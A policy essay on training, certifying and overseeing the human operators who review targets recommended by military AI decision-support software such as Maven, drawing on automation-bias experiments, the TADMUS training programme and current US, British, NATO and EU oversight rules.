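The US Army has begun selecting technical specialists. It created 49B, an AI and machine-learning specialty for officers, on 31 October 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Serving officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026 and were due to move into the field by 1 October. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* presents the field as part of the Army's shift to a force that relies on data and AI.

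*Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*, from the Association of the United States Army, reports that officers with advanced academic and technical backgrounds in AI are the most competitive candidates for the path. Those selected receive graduate-level training. In a related software specialty, a group of sergeants graduated in June as software operations technicians, whom the Army wants to pair with soldiers skilled in AI, according to *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers* (Morris, 2026).

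These criteria make sense for choosing someone to maintain and evaluate a system, although the Army has published no evidence that they predict success. They make less sense for choosing an analyst or an approving officer. For example, a degree in machine learning would not have helped a battle manager in the Air Force trials see that cloud made an infrared-guided weapon unsuitable.

The experiments also provide little evidence that technical knowledge can substitute for expertise in the subject. Among cadets and civilians who received wrong advice about aircraft, knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow it. Across nine countries, reliance rose and then fell as AI background increased. Experience in the task has more support, since it helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions about mammograms, though not reliably.

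According to Roth and colleagues, expertise can help partly because experts often recognise a situation as similar to one they remember, then consider whether the earlier solution would work again. A newcomer lacks these remembered cases, even with a good understanding of neural networks. An AI specialist may know that a model trained on snowy images is unreliable in a desert, but an analyst is needed to identify the object in the desert as a water tanker.

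That expertise may be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people for these roles, according to The Decoder's summary of his interview with the *Los Angeles Times*. This is one general's recollection, without staffing figures, but he was trying to fill the posts himself.

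Cuts to civilian-harm teams have since removed other people who could spot a wrong target. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the wider programme, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, ended in 2025.

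Selection works only when there are many more candidates than posts. If 200 qualified people apply for 20 targeting jobs, even a modestly accurate test could improve the staff noticeably. If 22 apply, a perfect test could exclude only two of them, and the command would gain more by persuading experienced targeting officers to stay.

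## Evidence on training operators

An armed force with few candidates for each post has to improve the operators it has. Researchers have tested several ways of preparing people to work with an automated aid: warning them about its errors, letting them experience those errors, telling them how reliable it is, and making them practise gathering evidence.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied 23 engineering students to compare warnings about an aid's failures with warnings plus experience of such failures. The students used the simulated life-support system from the Berlin experiment described earlier, in which an aid raises an alarm when something breaks and names the fault. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also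 missed two of ten faults during training, and an experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Aid's failure in the test | Students misled after a warning only | Students misled after a warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
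| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. The warning alone did little. The warned students learned almost as much from missing a single fault during the test as the others had from training with failures. The other students could make that first mistake in training, where it did no harm.

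The training also did not carry over from one kind of error to the other. Students who had practised with faults that the aid missed were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. In a companion experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. A course for imagery analysts therefore needs both harmless objects that the software has marked as launchers and real launchers that it has missed.

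In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested a larger group of 88 students. The students first learned to diagnose faults by hand, then worked with the aid after the usual warning. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had received only the warning.

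It is less clear how long the protection lasted. When the final wrong diagnosis came after five correct ones, none of the 22 students with an early failure followed it, compared with 6 of the 22 without. When it came after 20 correct diagnoses and about two hours, 2 students with an early failure and 3 without followed it. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit faded. Students with an early failure did keep checking more throughout the two hours, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others.

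Opening the evidence did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report another experiment in which 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every contradicting reading. Students who caught the error had slowed down when a reading conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it did not. Instructors should therefore ask trainees to write down what the evidence shows, such as the date of an image or the length of a vehicle, instead of giving credit for opening the file.

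### Reliability figures and compulsory practice

An operator who is warned only that software "can fail" does not know whether it fails once in a thousand cases or once in three. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a rifle-mounted device that helps soldiers recognise friendly troops. The device sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes back, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken.

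Participants found it hard to estimate how reliable the device was. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the device appropriately. The researchers judged this by comparing each participant's readiness to shoot with the response criterion that would have given the best results at that level of reliability.

An armed force can give its operators a reliability figure only if someone has measured it, and the figure holds only under conditions similar to those of the measurement. It also does not identify which alerts are wrong. Display design can help. In another of the experiments Bryant describes, participants were better at telling friend from enemy when the display showed reliability as a symbol that faded as reliability dropped.

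Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tested compulsory practice in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Participants gathered evidence about ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often, but still performed better than they had without it.

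Some of that improvement may have come from the aid rather than the practice. Testing a group that had the aid from the start but no compulsory practice would separate the two effects. The participants also checked less as soon as they were free to, so instructors cannot assume that trainees who check every source in class will do the same at work.

### How failure training can overshoot

People lose trust quickly after a system fails and regain it slowly as it gives correct advice. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis. It recovered over later correct ones but never reached the level seen in students who had not experienced a failure. The distrust did very little harm, because the students could check each diagnosis against clear readings without taking detectably longer. Distrust does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous.

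Suppose an analyst looking at blurred images can tell a launcher from a tanker 80 per cent of the time. The software is right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's. In 1,000 images they will disagree about 260 times, and the software will be right in 180 of those cases (69 per cent). If the analyst has just finished a course in which half of the software's labels were wrong, she may assume that it is right only half the time at work too. She would then expect to be right in 80 per cent of their disagreements, so she would keep her own answer every time. She would make 200 mistakes in the 1,000 images, twice as many as if she had always followed the software.

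Trainees would learn to trust the software too much if it were always right during the course. But a course with a realistic error rate may include too few errors to learn from. If the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 40 realistic cases will include about two errors. An instructor can start with a short block containing many errors, so that trainees learn what errors look like, and tell them that it is unrepresentative. A longer block at the measured error rate then teaches them how often to expect errors.

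Trainees also need cases that nobody could settle from the evidence provided. If every case has a clear answer, trainees learn to choose between accepting and rejecting but get no practice in recognising when they need another image or a colleague's opinion.

Training needs to portray the enemy threat, as well as the software, in realistic proportions. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. After a briefing that warned of a general threat, they reported more enemies, but were not significantly better at recognising the real ones and made slightly more false alarms. A course that opens every exercise with a warning of imminent attack could unintentionally lower trainees' threshold for reporting an enemy.

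### TADMUS and the lessons of the Vincennes

The US Navy's largest effort to train crews for such decisions was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace its origin to the Vincennes incident and the attack on the USS Stark. The programme covered teamwork, individual reasoning, stress and new displays for the captain and the officer directing the ship's weapons.

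TADMUS instructors taught four kinds of teamwork behaviour: exchanging information, communicating clearly, supporting colleagues, and showing initiative or leadership. Supporting colleagues includes catching their errors. On the Vincennes, for example, an officer who heard the mistaken report that the airliner was descending could have checked the altitude on his own console before repeating it. After each simulated battle, team members recalled specific moments when they had worked together well or badly, with less help from the instructor each time.

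Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the training and the new displays each improved performance under stress when researchers tested them separately. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people. TADMUS research also found that team members communicate better when they have learned what information their colleagues need. For example, an imagery analyst who has spent a day assembling target folders might be quicker to mention that an image is old.

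Johnston and colleagues planned a final experiment to test training and displays together. Eight six-person teams would have both, and another eight would have only the usual simulator. That comparison could show whether the combination worked, but not how much of the benefit came from training. The full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers cut it to 5½ to fit the students' timetable. They had also struggled to get assessors to agree on how well teams made decisions, and had to write more precise criteria and train the assessors. Instructors who score targeting exercises are likely to have the same problem.

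The critical-thinking course was instead meant to help officers when the facts fit no familiar pattern. Freeman (1998), in *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making*, describes a cycle called STEP. The officer builds a story to explain what an aircraft is doing, tests it against the evidence, evaluates how believable it is, and plans in case it is wrong.

Officers test a story with an exercise called the Crystal Ball Technique. They imagine that an infallible source has told them their conclusion is wrong, and they have to explain how it could be wrong despite the evidence. The source then rejects that explanation, and they must find another.

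One officer's experience shows how this works. A slow, low aircraft was approaching his cruiser from the direction of Iran without answering transponder queries. Everything except its speed suggested an attack, so he looked for reasons why an attacker might fly slowly:

- It might be searching for the ship by eye, but it was flying straight instead of in a search pattern.
- It might already know the ship's position, but it was not heading directly for it.
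- It might be searching by radar, but it was giving off no signals.
- It might intend to fire blind, which he thought unlikely.

He held fire and warned the aircraft by pointing his fire-control radar at it. The aircraft switched on its transponder and gave a friendly reply.

Freeman took such incidents from interviews with experienced officers, who may remember their successes better than their failures. The method also takes time, and a Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not have gone through four explanations. It is better suited to reviewing a target folder. An officer reading about a "naval building" could ask how the label might be wrong even if every document in the folder is genuine. For example, the building may have changed since someone labelled it.

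In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested critical-thinking training on Army officers and found that it did not reduce their confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to information. This is reassuring for any commanders who worry that teaching officers to question their conclusions will make them hesitant, but the training should have made officers who were overconfident beforehand less sure.

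### One exercise from start to finish

These results can be combined in a single exercise. The following example is hypothetical.

The instructor shows the trainee, a targeting officer, a satellite image of a long vehicle beside a warehouse. The image has no label from the software, and she has three minutes to identify the vehicle. She writes that it is probably a fuel tanker and puts the chance of a missile launcher at 40 per cent. With this written answer, the instructor can later check whether the software changed her mind and whether it should have.

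The software then labels the vehicle a launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91, and recommends a strike. The folder contains two supporting reports.

She now checks the source and date of each item and writes down what it shows. The image is 40 minutes old. The first report is a radar detection from the previous day, two kilometres away, and may be of a different vehicle. The second report's source line shows that another program generated it from the same image, so it is not the separate confirmation it appears to be. She also checks which sensors have covered the area and finds that none has been used to look for people around the warehouse in the past six hours.

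The operator can accept the recommendation, reject it or escalate. The independent evidence is weak, the vehicle is not moving and nothing suggests it is about to fire. She escalates and asks for a drone to check for a launching arm or fuel hoses, and for people nearby. Naming the missing facts matters because a request to "take another look" could produce another picture from the same angle.

The instructor then shows her the drone footage, in which a hose runs from the vehicle to a pump. Accepting the recommendation would have been a mistake. If she had rejected it outright, she would have been right about the vehicle, but she did not have enough evidence to be sure. In the next case, a similar vehicle is a real launcher, and the evidence is good enough to accept the recommendation at once. Without such cases, she might learn to escalate everything.

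Later cases should show the software's label from the beginning, as operators would often see it at work. Some images should contain a launcher that the software missed and therefore did not label.

Suppose three trainees each work through 100 recommendations, of which 85 are right, 10 are wrong and 5 cannot be judged without more evidence.

| Trainee | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 10 | Right recommendations rejected, out of 85 | Average time per case |
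|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 40 seconds |
| B | 2 | 25 | 50 seconds |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 minutes |

A single accuracy score would rank A, with 10 errors, well above B, with 27. If a wrong strike counts as much as nine missed targets, A's weighted error total is 74 and B's is 43, so B ranks higher. The two trainees also need different help. A needs more practice with cases where the software's advice is wrong, while B has become too suspicious of the software and needs to see how often it is right.

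C makes the fewest errors but would need almost seven hours for the 100 cases, compared with just over an hour for A. The instructor might help C work faster, or tell the commander that careful checking takes four minutes per case. Time spent waiting for a drone should count towards the average time per case. Otherwise, a trainee could avoid both kinds of error by escalating every case, without the waits affecting their average.

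### Unaided practice and software updates

Operators also need practice without the decision-support system, and the skill most at risk is probably the one the software has taken over. In one of the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students managed faults by hand, worked with an aid for several sessions, and then returned to working by hand. Students who never had an aid became better at manual control, as did those whose aid only diagnosed faults or recommended actions. Those whose aid also carried out the actions did not improve as much. All the groups continued to improve at diagnosis, perhaps because students with an aid still had to check its diagnoses.

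An analyst who searches only images that software has already marked may therefore get worse at searching, as the Polish doctors seem to have done, while staying good at judging marked objects. A unit could test this by giving analysts unmarked images from its archive every few months and comparing the results with their earlier scores. The Berlin experiments lasted only hours, so they cannot show how often analysts need practice with unmarked images, and the unit's own records would be a better guide.

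A software update can make an operator's experience out of date. Suppose a new version of an image classifier makes 60 errors per 1,000 images, down from 100, but 30 of the 60 are of a kind the old version never made. Analysts who learned to recognise the old errors may miss the new ones. People in the Berlin experiments learned to guard only against the type of failure they had met, so general experience with the software may not protect analysts against new types.

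Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, use the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Boeing moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and added software to make it handle like the older 737. Boeing could then sell it as an update and spare airlines the extensive retraining a new type would have required. Data from a faulty sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed. Better training would have addressed only part of the problem, because the design and its certification had also failed.

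Developers who update an AI-DSS every few weeks cannot expect staff to repeat a course each time. A reasonable compromise is to run each new version on a fixed set of past cases with known answers. A short notice is enough if only the layout has changed, but if the errors have changed, operators should practise on examples of the new ones before using the new version for real targets.

### Aviation, commerce and current courses for Maven

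Airline pilots return to a simulator regularly, often every six months, and must pass a check there to keep flying. They practise engine failures and other emergencies they may never meet in flight. Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving officers with flying backgrounds, propose a similar approach for military AI, with continuous training for operators and monitoring of both the operators and the software.

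Flight simulation is a useful comparison, but targeting is harder to simulate than flying. Engineers understand engine failures well enough to reproduce them, and instructors know the right response. An image classifier may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and a case from a past war may have no confirmed answer. A targeting simulator would therefore need a steady supply of investigated mistakes, including those that embarrassed the force.

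Commercial training is usually shorter. A new user of office software might watch a video or follow a tutorial, then learn by making mistakes. This is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but it works less well when a product is dangerous. Tesla tells drivers to watch the road while Autopilot is steering, but Christianson and colleagues cite fatal crashes in which the driver was looking at a phone or was not in the driver's seat. Those drivers had instructions but did not have to pass regular checks that they were following them.

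There is little public information on whether current courses for the Maven Smart System resemble the aviation model or the commercial one. The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy separates people who lead AI projects, build systems or use them at work, so that each group can have suitable lessons. This division is sensible, but it does not show whether a targeting officer who finishes a course can reject a bad target.

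Everyone in NATO's Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, can now use Maven. According to Forces News, Colonel David recently led the alliance's first AI wargaming experiment of its kind, at Oxford Brookes University. Training meant to win over the sceptics he calls the "frozen middle" could easily make operators' trust in the software less well calibrated, because an instructor who wants to persuade them has a reason to show cases where the software is right. Measuring success by the number of active users would hide this problem.

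### Whether AI literacy helps

The evidence that AI literacy reduces automation bias is weak, although many proposals call for more of it. AI literacy means a general understanding of how AI works and where it goes wrong. Knowledge of AI did not predict which West Point cadets followed wrong advice, and 20 hours of AI training did not stop doctors in Pakistan from accepting convincing errors. In Berlin, most of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail missed its first silent failure.

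Christianson and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite road safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, apparently because they felt safer. They argue that people who learn about this tendency can correct it. That may be true of drivers, who can see how fast they are going, but an analyst who has stopped paying attention to the images has no similar way to notice unless somebody tests her.

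Failure training did not eliminate automation bias in Berlin either, which fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent it. But a drop from 9 of 44 students to 2 would matter a great deal in a targeting cell.

Specific knowledge of a system seems to help operators, preferably when it comes from experience. For example, an analyst who knows that a model often labels fuel tankers as launchers in desert images can use that on the next image, which is harder to do with the general fact that neural networks can be unreliable on unfamiliar data. General AI literacy is probably more valuable to the people who buy and evaluate systems, because they have to ask how a developer measured a system's accuracy.

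### Training commanders and organisations

Commanders need to take part in exercises as well as see a demonstration of the software, because their decisions determine how much time everyone else gets for checking. In the TADMUS team exercises, a student played the captain and led the second briefing and debriefing. In a similar exercise for targeting, a commander could set the pace for staff working through 100 folders with planted errors, first at four minutes per folder and then at 40 seconds. The instructor would then show the commander how many wrong targets the staff had approved at each speed. Commanders should also practise responding to a warning that the intelligence behind a target is old, when waiting for a fresh check would delay the whole plan.

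Some specialists argue that organisations need training too, because an analyst who has learned to question a recommendation will soon stop if superiors treat questions as obstruction. Britain's defence ministry adopted this idea after the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised flawed intelligence and groupthink. The ministry's guidance encourages staff of any rank to challenge a plan, and recommends red teams, which are groups assigned to find its weaknesses.

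The experiments on automated aids provide little evidence about this argument because they tested training for individuals and small teams. The Minab strike is better evidence for it. The analyst's 2019 note about the building never reached the official database, so more training for that analyst would have made no difference.

An armed force can also rehearse correcting its target database. Exercise staff could plant a harmless error in a training copy, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and wait for an analyst to report it. They would then record how long the correction took to reach the database, the Maven display and the commander's target list, and who had to approve it at each stage.

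## Oversight rules and staffing

Staff who have learned to question a doubtful target still need a commander who gives them time to do it. A rule can require the commander to allow that time, but only if it covers decision-support systems and someone enforces it. The main rules on human oversight differ widely in coverage and enforcement.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover military AI-DSS? |
|---|---|---|
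| Duty to verify targets under the law of war | Binds states and their forces | Yes, whatever the source of the target |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise or waive it | Mostly not |
| JSP 936, Britain's directive on AI in defence | Binds the defence ministry, which can revise it | Yes |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Political commitment by the allies | Yes |
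| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines | No |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation incidents | Law, with national penalties | No |

The duty to verify targets is the only binding rule discussed here that covers military decision support and that a defence ministry cannot change on its own. It requires whatever checks are feasible, which leaves much to the commander's judgment.

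### The US directive and the bills to extend it

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

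The directive's scope has an awkward boundary. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and prioritizing them. The directive therefore seems to apply to a ranking that a missile battery's own software produces, but not to the same ranking from a separate program such as Maven.

The Pentagon's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 prioritized faster adoption. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The requirement seems to have survived, because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still treated it as current policy in June. The letter objects that nobody has defined the requirement's terms and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive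 containing it without a vote in Congress.

Congress has considered extending the rules through the annual defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the guidelines would cover target development and the choice of weapons, which make up most of what Maven does for a targeting officer.

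The Senate version is more detailed, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). It would require "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that a commander or operator can understand the circumstances, make sure the use of force is lawful, and supervise, interrupt or end it. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need and train staff to question, override or disengage them.

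Those are the July versions, and negotiators may have changed them. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the combined text on 8 December. The text will not become law until both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

According to Just Security, none of the Senate proposals settles how much time, information and independence an operator needs. An officer with a stop button and 20 seconds for each folder could satisfy the part of the definition about interrupting an attack and still have no chance of spotting an error.

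### British, NATO and international commitments

Britain's JSP 936, published by the defence ministry in November 2024, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. It requires the people responsible for a system to understand it well enough for their role, and it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Staff must follow it, but a civilian harmed by a British strike could not sue under it.

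NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They include clear human responsibility, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Each ally has to turn the principles into orders for its own forces, and the traceability principle does not specify which records a headquarters should keep.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 (*United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, American Journal of International Law, 2023). It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. The training provision covers commanders as well as analysts, but it is not legally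 binding and sets no test of whether the training worked.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that such declarations refer vaguely to "responsibility" and may obscure duties that states already have. One such duty, for states that have joined Additional Protocol I, is to review the lawfulness of new weapons and methods of warfare, but Blanchard and Bruun found it unclear how far this applies to an AI-DSS. The ICRC argues that software needs a review if it influences how forces use their weapons.

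### What civilian law requires

The EU AI Act imposes more specific duties for civilian use. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

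A separate duty to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act scheduled most of the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules on trained oversight therefore apply to a company that uses AI to screen job applicants but not to an army that uses it to shortlist targets. Governments wanted to keep control of defence, and armies need to keep the weaknesses of their targeting software secret. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the software without making those weaknesses public, so the need for secrecy does not explain why armies should have weaker duties.

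European aviation law is the better model for learning from mistakes. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report within 72 hours any event that could endanger an aircraft, even if nobody was harmed. Their employer must analyse each significant event, normally within three months. The employer may not punish people for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk.

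### Checking the target

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Most of the listed organisations campaign or do research on the subject, and none has access to the Pentagon's approval records. The witnesses' warning is nonetheless consistent with the experiments, in which people often accepted wrong advice they could have checked. Blanchard and Bruun describe the extreme case, in which officers approve so passively that a decision-support system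 works as an autonomous weapon.

Approvers are more likely to catch an error if they can see how old the information is. Stale data contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, and displaying the age and source of each item addresses that problem. The experiments suggest that showing sources helps people reject wrong advice, although some people open the contradicting evidence and follow the advice anyway.

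A date can also mislead. If the display shows when someone last edited an entry, a clerk who corrects the spelling of a street will make a ten-year-old description look new. The useful date is when someone last checked what the building is used for, shown with the name of the office that checked.

An independent second review is meant to catch errors that one person misses. The EU AI Act requires one for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In the Swedish mammography trial, two radiologists read the riskiest scans, and the whole procedure found more cancers. But in Skitka's study, pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict, or reads the same folder,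 may catch no further errors.

A bill from three House members would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Commanders could no longer use one AI program to confirm another's output, but they could still rely on the official US target database. At Minab, a commander could have "verified" the school as a naval building by looking up the same database entry that was wrong. The rule would work better if it required evidence independent of the original claim's source.

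Limits on the number of cases per reviewer help prevent rushed reviews. For example, six reviewers who each work eight hours a day and need ten minutes per case can review 288 cases a day. If the commander wants 400 strikes a day, the reviewers have only 7.2 minutes per case. A limit would force the commander to find three more reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

Nobody has tested a caseload limit on targeting staff. The best support for one is the laboratory finding that people with competing tasks miss many more of a system's failures than people who only monitor it. A limit that counts folders but ignores the reviewer's radio traffic and briefings could therefore leave out much of the workload that leads to missed failures. A headquarters could also evade the limit by counting a street of 30 buildings as one case.

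### Checking the people who approve

CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that their units be certified regularly. This addresses the problem of people who have an account but can't vet a target. Airline pilots work under a similar system, and the failure training in Berlin suggests that practice with errors can help. No study has shown that certified targeting officers catch more bad recommendations than uncertified ones.

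Certification is easy to weaken without abolishing it. Examiners may score only overall accuracy, which favours candidates who accept every recommendation the system makes. Commanders who are short of staff may grant waivers, and a certificate earned on last year's software is weak evidence that an operator can catch errors introduced by an update. The number of waivers and the date of each person's last test are therefore worth publishing inside the force.

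Tests with planted errors measure what staff do at work, when they are tired and not expecting an examination. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a headquarters, a planted target folder would need a lock that stops the software from sending it to a weapon, because Maven can pass an approved target straight to the artillery.

Ten wrong cases are too few to judge anyone reliably, as in a selection test, so a headquarters would need to plant about 50. The test stops measuring whether staff catch errors once they learn to recognise the planted cases, perhaps because these always arrive on a Monday or contain the same mistake.

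Override logs are meant to show whether people ever reject the software's advice, but they are hard to interpret on their own. Suppose officers override 20 out of 1,000 recommendations, each time correctly. The log would look the same whether 25 recommendations were wrong and the officers caught most of them, or 100 were wrong and they missed 80.

A second team could tell the difference by rechecking a random 100 of the 980 accepted recommendations. It would expect to find about eight errors if 80 of the 980 were wrong, and probably one or none if only five were. The log therefore has to record acceptances as well as overrides.

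Logs also have to be kept until the investigation is over. The EU AI Act's minimum of six months would be too short for the Minab strike, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry almost eight months later. US Central Command could not establish whether AI contributed to the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and a log kept for longer might have shown whether it did.

### Reporting errors and stopping a strike

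Incident reports can help one unit avoid repeating an error that another has already discovered. For an AI-DSS, the most useful reports would often describe near misses, such as an analyst finding a clinic in a target folder the day before a strike. Both July versions of the US defence bill would create a system for recording AI failures. However, Just Security found that few of the Senate bills require reports on civilian harm or on operators who relied too much on the software. Such a system could record every Maven crash but miss every case in which the software worked normally and an officer approved a wrong label.

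Aviation's experience supports protecting people who report their own mistakes, but this protection is harder to offer after a strike that killed civilians. A reasonable policy would follow the aviation rule and protect honest errors but not recklessness. Reporting is a formality if the reports change nothing, as happened with the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school. A force should track how many reports it received, how many entries it corrected, and how quickly it corrected them.

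Authority to stop a strike is for cases where someone has noticed an error and a superior wants to continue. An officer on the USS Vincennes suspected that the aircraft was an airliner, and people reportedly warned about old intelligence before the Minab strike. They could all speak up, but apparently none of them could force a delay.

Letting reviewers pause a strike is safer than letting them cancel it, because a junior officer who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and cancels the response could get a ship's crew killed. Armed forces could let any reviewer pause a planned strike until a named commander has answered the objection in writing, and limit pauses under attack to the seconds available. If nobody pauses a strike for a year, the targets may all have been sound, or reviewers may have feared that objecting would hurt their careers. The force could find out by checking whether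 reviewers missed planted errors and what happened to the last people who objected.

### Responsible-AI officers and civilian-harm staff

CSET proposes that each unit have a responsible-AI officer to run these safeguards, modeled on the officers who already handle safety and accidents. The officer would explain new information about the system, document its flaws and users' mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority.

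Reporting above the unit's commander is the most valuable part of the officer's role, because the commander may be the one setting the pace. That value would be lost if the commander wrote the officer's performance review or gave the job to a lieutenant with five other duties. Britain's arrangement has the opposite weakness, because a senior officer has the rank to challenge a commander but will rarely see how an analyst works on a night shift.

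After a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people across the department, according to Crootof. They helped commanders understand where civilians were, assessed deaths after strikes and applied the lessons to later operations. Their number has reportedly been cut by 90 per cent, which would leave about 17.

US Central Command's original team of ten, working 40 hours a week, would have needed a little over two weeks to spend ten minutes on each of the 5,500 targets that US forces had struck in Iran by 11 March. The one person who reportedly remained would have needed 23 weeks.

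Crootof writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policies as well as the posts, while Just Security found in July that the policies remained intact on paper. The difference matters less to a targeting officer than to Congress. An officer who wants advice about a building next to a market needs someone in post to give it, but a future defence secretary could refill the posts sooner if the policies still exist. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would make the central civilian-harm office harder to abolish by writing it into law.

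These specialists are especially relevant to AI-DSS because they studied misidentification. Crootof cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Software that nominates more targets can multiply such errors if its data are poor. In the other half of the incidents, forces had not mistaken civilians for the enemy, so better identification alone would not have prevented the harm.

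### The case for speed

Every check takes time, and delays can lead to deaths. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI gives US forces an advantage in targeting cycles, among other things, and that "we absolutely have to stay ahead". The argument for speed is strongest when an enemy is already shooting. A launcher that survives ten more minutes may fire again, and a force that reviews more slowly than its opponent may lose units it could have saved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which argues for a legal minimum of human involvement, accepts that autonomous engagements have many advantages.

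A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the target. Suppose 5 per cent of nominated launchers are really civilian vehicles, a wrong strike kills four people, and a ten-minute check catches half the mistakes. The check then saves an average of 0.1 lives per nomination. Suppose also that each launch kills two people.

| Target | Lives the ten-minute delay costs, per nomination | Is the check worth it? |
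|---|---|---|
| Launcher that fires once an hour | 0.32 | No |
| Launcher that fires once every five hours | 0.06 | Yes, narrowly |
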